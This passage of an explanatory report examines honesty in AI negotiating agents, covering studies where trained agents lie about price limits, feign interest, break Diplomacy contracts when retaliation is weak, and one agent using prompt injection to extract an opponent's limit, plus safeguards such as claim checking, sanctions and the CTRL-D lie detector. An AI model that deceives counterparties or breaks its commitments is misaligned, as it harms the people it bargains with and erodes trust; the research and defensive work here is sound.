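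Training for profit lowered honesty by 0.35 points for buyers and by as much as 0.72 for sellers when the trained side knew the other's limit. In one version, trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money.

Part of this drop may reflect higher prices instead of new false sentences. In one example, an untrained seller offers a "fair price" for salt and asks for $5.50. After training, the seller again offers a "fair price" but asks for $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The first conversation scores 2 for honesty and the second scores 0. The wording of the opening messages barely changed, but the higher price made it more misleading. The paper prints only these messages, so a lie may have come later.

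### Whether false claims pay

The best-known estimate of the benefit of misrepresentation comes from NegotiationArena (2024), a test platform built by Bianchi and colleagues. They gave some agents personas such as "cunning" or "desperate". Pretending to be desperate could raise payoffs by about 20%, according to the summary in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*. Because the researchers assigned the personas, this result doesn't show how often models pretend unprompted.

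Newer results show less benefit from lying. *PieArena* found only a small association between lying more than an opponent and getting a larger share. In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents with access to the other side's limit misled their opponents and still got the worse deal. As a seller with access to the buyer's limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 29% of the available gain, and the buyer got 70%.

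The offers explain most of this. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit often opened with a bid below it, while the informed sellers opened more modestly and conceded more. With GPT-5.2, suppressing all messages roughly halved the uninformed buyers' advantage, so the informed sellers did better even though they lost the chance to mislead. Both negotiators were copies of the same model, and a person might respond differently to a plea or a bluff.

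### The missing comparison of designs

None of the main studies directly compares the honesty of modular and end-to-end negotiators. He et al. measured utility, fairness, agreement, length and human-likeness. The freight study measured savings, agreement and the number of rounds. Miceli-Barone et al. note that the early work on learned negotiators did not audit honesty.

Cicero's developers found that its messages matched its plans more often when the language model received the planned moves. This is only partial evidence about which part of the system produces false statements, because both versions had the same separate planner and matching a plan is only one part of honesty.

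*PieArena* also tested agents with and without two modules, one to track the state of the negotiation and one to plan goals and tactics. Adding them reduced Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate from 26.8% to 19.1% and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 18.2% to 11.1%, but raised GPT-4.1's from 32.9% to 45.7%. An explicit plan therefore doesn't reliably make an agent more or less honest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating strategy from wording, because the modules change both what the agent offers and what it writes.

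A direct test would use the same language model in both designs and give both agents the same facts about the item, their limits and their preferences. The offers would also have to match, so researchers could record the end-to-end agent's offers and have the modular agent's generator word them at the same points in the conversation. Any difference in false claims would then come from the wording. Letting each agent bargain freely would show whether the designs also lead to different offers and deals.

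The researchers would need to mark each claim as true, false or unsupported, and record whom the errors favour. They should also check whether the claim appeared in the agent's plan before it appeared in the message. If the plan could represent the claim, this check would show whether a false claim came from the strategy or was introduced when the message was written.

Counting false sentences does not measure their effect on the listener. To measure that, researchers could ask people what they believe about the agent's limit before and after a false claim, then repeat the negotiation without it. If the seller of the television asks for $245 without the claim and accepts $210 with it, the claim has a measurable cost, whichever part of the program produced it.

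## Rules and safeguards for honest bargaining

A buyer forced to reveal that they would pay $260 for the television would bargain badly, so any workable standard of honesty has to let negotiators keep secrets. Many standards also let them bluff about their limits. The professional rules for American lawyers, who negotiate for clients much as an agent does for its user, distinguish fairly clearly between these bluffs and forbidden lies.

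### What a lawyer may bluff about

Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids lawyers who represent a client from knowingly making a "false statement of material fact or law" to others. Under an official comment quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, estimates of what something is worth and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily do not count as material facts. So a lawyer whose client would settle for $40,000 can say that the client won't take less than $50,000.

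According to ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*, the association's ethics committee accepted this leeway in a 2006 opinion but warned that it has limits. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) discusses the committee's example of a forbidden lie, in which an employer's lawyer tells a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing it would cost $20. An article titled *Office of the General Counsel* adds that a lawyer may not settle a case while hiding the client's death, or misstate how much insurance is available.

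According to the comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*, lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side. But a lawyer can misrepresent something by endorsing another person's false statement, and sometimes by failing to act.

By these standards, a buyer with $260 to spend could say "I won't go above $200". "I only have $200" is more doubtful, because the buyer's funds resemble the amount of insurance available. Inventing a new lamp would not be allowed, but feigning interest in worthless books probably would, since the committee also exempts statements about negotiating goals and willingness to compromise.

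The rule is hard to apply to programs because it binds lawyers, not software or the people who use it, and covers only statements the speaker knows are false. When the Craigslist agent built by He and colleagues reuses a sentence about a new lamp, it has no record of any lamp, and its user may never read the message. A similar rule for agents would need to specify what the developer or user should have checked.

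### Inviting trust

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a 2021 philosophy paper, explains why bluffs about limits might be acceptable. It argues that a lie is unethical when it breaches trust that the speaker has invited. Whether the speaker has invited trust depends partly on convention, not only on the speaker's intentions.

In the paper's example, a used-car dealer tells a customer that the car can't be bought for less than $25,000 in the area, then offers it for $24,500. The customer claims to have a budget of $20,000. Both are lying, but neither expects the other to take such claims literally. The dealer also claims that the firm's mechanics recently certified the airbags. Customers expect the truth about safety, so this claim is unethical if it is false.

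The price example is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. "You can't buy this car for less than $25,000 in this area" sounds like a claim about other dealers' prices as well as the speaker's own limit. A customer who can't easily check those prices has some reason to rely on the claim.

The paper also offers an economic argument that expected lies do little harm. Suppose a seller's agent overstates a car's value by a dollars. Each extra dollar raises the buyer's estimate by λ, the weight the buyer gives to the agent's statements, and exaggerating costs the company c(a), for instance in lost reputation. A profit-maximising agent exaggerates until the cost of one more dollar equals its benefit:

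c′(a) = λ

If c(a) is a²/2,000 and λ is 0.5, the agent exaggerates by $500. A buyer who knows this subtracts $500 and isn't misled. But the buyer would also subtract $500 from an honest agent's figure. This would lower the buyer's estimate of the car's value by $250, so the honest agent would be worse off because other agents lie.

Buyers can protect themselves this way only if they know how much to subtract. Most people who bargained with Nazari and colleagues' lying agents didn't test a false claim about preferences, even though a simple counter-offer would have exposed it.

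### Why machines might need a stricter standard

The 2021 paper gives a reason for treating machines differently from people. People may trust a chatbot's claims about prices as readily as its claims about airbags, and a chatbot has no face or voice that could reveal a bluff. Bargaining conventions also vary by country. The paper suggests that a bluff acceptable in the United States could be unethical in Scandinavia, where negotiators may expect each other to disclose their preferences from the start. An online agent may have no information about which convention its partner follows.

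Another reason for safeguards is that an agent can mislead far more sellers than a person can. It can repeat an invented story, such as having a sick mother, in thousands of conversations with sellers who have no way to compare what they were told.

The paper argues against a strict honesty standard with the example of a car dealer who truthfully says that $32,000 is the lowest possible price. The customer assumes this is a bluff, offers $26,000 and leaves feeling slighted. The paper concludes that a chatbot that never lies can serve both sides worse than one that lies ethically. But the dealer's mistake was to open with the lowest price. An honest dealer could have offered the car at $35,000, declined to name a lowest price and come down to $32,000. If $26,000 was the most the customer would pay, no lie could have produced a worthwhile deal.

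Disclosure matters because people need to know what kind of negotiator they face before they can decide how much to believe. Lewis and colleagues falsely told the people who bargained with their 2017 agents that their partners were human, which encouraged them to apply human conventions to a program that did not understand those conventions. Telling people that their partner is a machine would not settle how they should interpret a bluff, and those who expect machines to be accurate might trust the bluff more. A clearer disclosure would also cover whether the agent may bluff about its limits.

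### Forbidding moves

A developer can prevent some misrepresentation before the agent writes anything. If the agent chooses from a list of moves, the program can set the probability of every forbidden move to zero and rescale the rest. For a set R of permitted moves, the new probability of a permitted move a is

π_R(a) = π(a) / Σ π(a′), summing over every a′ in R

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of holding its position, a 30% chance of moving elsewhere and a 20% chance of attacking a neighbour. If it agrees not to attack, the probabilities become 62.5%, 37.5% and 0, so it can't break the agreement even if it would gain by doing so.

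In haggling, the same method could stop a seller from withdrawing an offer or an agent from requesting items that are worthless to it. The second rule would end feigned interest, but it would also block some innocent opening bids. The method can't stop the generator from adding a new lamp to a permitted offer, because it restricts only moves, and adding the lamp isn't one.

### Contracts between Diplomacy agents

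Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) used this technique to study promises in Diplomacy in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*. Their agents sent each other formal contracts instead of English messages. The DeepMind researchers started with programs that had learned to play without talking, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning, and added two ways to negotiate.

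Under one protocol, two players could agree to peace for the coming turn, which barred each from moving into a province the other occupied, entering the other's supply centres or helping anyone else do so. Under the other protocol, each player could propose exact moves for itself and a partner, then chose one of the contracts it had sent or received. A contract took effect if both sides chose it.

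The agents looked for good contracts by simulating what might happen with and without each one. They sought the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. For example, a contract that raises both players' chances of winning by 4 percentage points (4 × 4 = 16) is better by this measure than one that raises them by 7 and 1 (7 × 1 = 7).

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't if the contracts specified exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often if the contracts were for peace. Each comparison used 10,000 games.

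Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The simplest agreed to contracts and then acted as if it had not. A more capable version assumed its partner would keep the contract and looked for the best move on that basis. It won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept their contracts.

### Making broken promises expensive

To defend the honest agents, the researchers made them remember broken contracts. One kind of agent refused to make contracts with a deviator for the rest of the game. This reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it.

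Another kind, the sanctioning agent, actively tried to make the deviator lose. It chose moves to maximise

V_i − αV_j

where V_i is its own estimated chance of winning, V_j is the deviator's and α is 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance and the deviator 15%, and another gives them 18% and 8%. The sanctioning agent picks the second move, giving up 2 percentage points of its own chance to take 7 from the deviator. When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than they did.

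Kramár and colleagues next optimised a deviator against six sanctioning agents. The deviator kept its contracts until breaking one would bring a large enough immediate gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tested different thresholds for both conditions and played over 40,000 games for each combination. The table shows the best results.

| Result for the optimised deviator | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
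|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in wins over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Wins in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions almost eliminated the advantage of a strategy that had won two or three times as often. But the deviator kept its promises only because breaking them rarely helped it. Its partners could rely on it for most of the game and still lose to a betrayal near the end. Kramár and colleagues note that people play Diplomacy this way too.

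The arrangement is also not fully stable. Punishing others hurts the punisher, especially when many players break contracts, so agents that keep learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games, reputation systems or something like courts might help.

Sanctions work only if the breach is visible and there is a later chance to respond. The game Diplomacy meets both conditions because it reveals every player's moves each turn. A television buyer who was promised free delivery and never receives it can leave a bad review, but one who overpaid because the seller lied about the lowest price they would accept will probably never find out. Sanctions can therefore discourage broken commitments but do little about bluffs, and they come only after the first victim has been harmed.

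### Checking claims before sending them

A false reason is easier to stop if the program checks the finished message. For the television seller, a checking program could work as follows:

1. Extract each factual claim from the message, such as "the lamp is new" or "I can't go below $230".
2. Look for it in a record of the listing, the owner's answers, the agent's limit and its earlier promises.
3. Send the message if the record supports every claim, and have the generator rewrite it if the record contradicts one.
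4. If the record contains nothing about a claim, remove the claim or ask the owner.

The last step matters most for fabricated reasons. The listing didn't mention scratches, so checking only for contradictions would not have caught the worker who assured a buyer that the television had none.

Related checks have had mixed results. Cicero's filter let through about a third of the contradictory test messages, and the language models that judged Miceli-Barone and colleagues' sellers disagreed widely about how many had lied. A developer who relies on a language model as a judge should first compare its ratings with careful human ones, and should use ordinary code to check anything as simple as a price.

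Even a perfect check of this kind would miss messages that mislead without stating anything false. It would pass "I've got lots of wheat", the evasive answer from the Catan player who was hiding rock. It would also pass a demand for worthless books, because the demand makes no claim, and an insincere promise, unless the record included what the agent planned to do.

### Rewarding truthful messages

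Developers can also train an agent to avoid false claims by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each one the training program detects. Suppose a false claim raises the agent's expected share of the gain by 0.05, but the program detects only a quarter of such claims. The penalty for each detected claim must then exceed 0.2 for lying to lower the agent's expected reward. If the program always misses certain kinds of lie, no penalty will discourage them, and training may push the agent towards them.

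*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* proposed a high penalty for unethical negotiating moves but did not test one. Its training plan has the bot always tell the truth when the assurance of trust falls below a threshold. But the paper's argument implies that the bot most needs to tell the truth when that assurance is high, so the condition was presumably reversed by mistake.

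*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* reports that training against deception over whole conversations reduced it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The paper's belief-misalignment measure is based on what the listener ends up believing, so a reward that uses it can in principle discourage feigned interest and misleading true statements as well as lies. But the trainer has to know the truth, which is possible for item values but not for a negotiator's claim to have a sick mother.

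Such training changes how the agent tends to behave but can't guarantee that any particular message is honest. It therefore suits kinds of deception that are difficult to describe in a rule, while a hard check is better for prices and known facts.

### Warning the listener

The safeguards above require whoever runs the agent to cooperate. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safeguard for the other party. The program, CTRL-D, looks for Diplomacy proposals that sound too good to be true.

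A parser first extracts the moves that the sender asks for and the moves that the sender promises. The program then uses Cicero's value network, which estimates how well a position will turn out, to compare outcomes under different moves. These comparisons are counterfactual, meaning that they concern what would happen if a player acted otherwise. Let i be the listener and j the sender. A hat marks a move in the proposal, and a plain a marks what the player might do instead:

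bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Bait is what the listener seems to gain by accepting, assuming the sender keeps the promise. Switch is what the listener loses if the sender breaks it. Edge is what a treacherous sender gains from the listener's acceptance.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support. Italy expects a score of 0.20 from its own plan and 0.26 from the proposal, so the bait is 0.06. If Italy helps and Austria betrays it, Italy gets 0.12, so the switch is 0.14. The betrayal gives Austria 0.24 if Italy has accepted and 0.15 if it hasn't, so the edge is 0.09. All three numbers are positive, which is a reason for suspicion. A neural network combines them with a numerical summary of the message's wording, and its output determines whether the message is flagged.

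Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from games between people, where senders had marked their own lies. The language model in the comparison was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with moves extracted by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
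| Language model judging each message | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Language model comparing promised and predicted moves | 14.7% | 6.5% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly. The language model that judged each message caught more than twice as many lies but also wrongly flagged 412 honest messages, so a player would soon ignore it.

The paper's stated goal is high recall, but CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. A warning from it deserves attention, but the absence of one is little evidence of honesty, since about 6% of the messages it didn't flag were lies, compared with 8% of all messages. Of the 61 missed lies, 41 gave the parser no specific moves to work with, which is often true of false excuses, feigned loyalty and withheld information.

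The program did worse on a larger collection of games that included Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of those flags by comparing the proposals with the senders' final orders. This method can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan, so the figure measures broken commitments more than insincerity.

No one used the program during a live game in these tests, so they don't show whether its warnings help people. Using it for haggling would require a good estimate of what each deal is worth to both sides. It would be well suited to checking an offer of a suspiciously cheap television, but it couldn't evaluate a buyer's claim that "I only have $200," because that promises the seller nothing. Wongkamjan and colleagues warn that future systems could use knowledge of such detectors to deceive people less detectably.

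### What users want from their agents

How much an agent loses by being honest depends on what the other side can exploit. In the Diplomacy experiments, agents that always kept their contracts lost badly to deviators until they could retaliate. In ordinary bargaining, *PieArena* found that lying more than an opponent was associated with only a small gain. An honest agent can also avoid some of the loss by refusing to reveal its limit.

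In Project Swap, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked as well. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading from the company's cheapest model to its stronger Opus model brought a gain six times as large. The experiment doesn't measure how much honesty hurts an agent's results, because either kind of agent can lie or tell the truth. But the result suggests that users give up little by choosing a considerate agent, at least among colleagues trading books.

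Some users may still want their agents to bluff. Earlier research suggested that people who negotiate through an agent are more inclined to be fair than those who negotiate directly. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, challenged this with three studies of which tactics people endorse. They found that people's choices depended on their past experience of negotiating, particularly bad experience. In the third study, first facing an agent designed to treat them badly made people more likely to endorse deception.

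A developer who simply follows users' wishes would therefore build agents whose honesty depends partly on how others have treated their users. If those agents deceive other people, those people may come to want deceptive agents too.

### Where developers draw the line

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It ranks ethical conduct, including honesty, above helpfulness to the user, but Claude is meant to weigh the two rather than apply the ranking mechanically. It also distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from third parties, whose interests it should merely take into account. When Claude bargains for a buyer, the buyer is a principal and the seller is a third party.

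The constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests. It also tells Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, including by creating false impressions with technically true statements. That is stricter than the lawyers' rule, which would let Claude bluff about a user's limit. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that publishing a standard doesn't ensure compliance. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, was the bread seller that lied about its limit.

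Anthropic appears to be still working out the details of how agents should negotiate for people. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was consulting law firms about this. According to Colliander's account of that report, Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. The reported uses ranged from haggling over goods to negotiating pay. The company declined to comment.

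One proposal was that users sign a document, like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It could record whether the user had authorised bluffing, which would help establish responsibility afterwards. But it would not make the bluff acceptable to the seller, who hadn't agreed to it.

Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user. Frequent checks would let the agent ask whether the television has a new lamp before claiming so, but they would also return some of the work to the user. In its Project Swap report, the company compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. It suggested that agents might need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Those requirements would protect the client, but protecting the other side would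 still require a rule about false statements.

The company was reportedly weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Some suspicion is reasonable, since one agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used prompt injection to try to extract private information from its opponent. Banning false statements or checking factual claims might not stop this, because a hidden instruction to reveal a limit may not contain any false claims.
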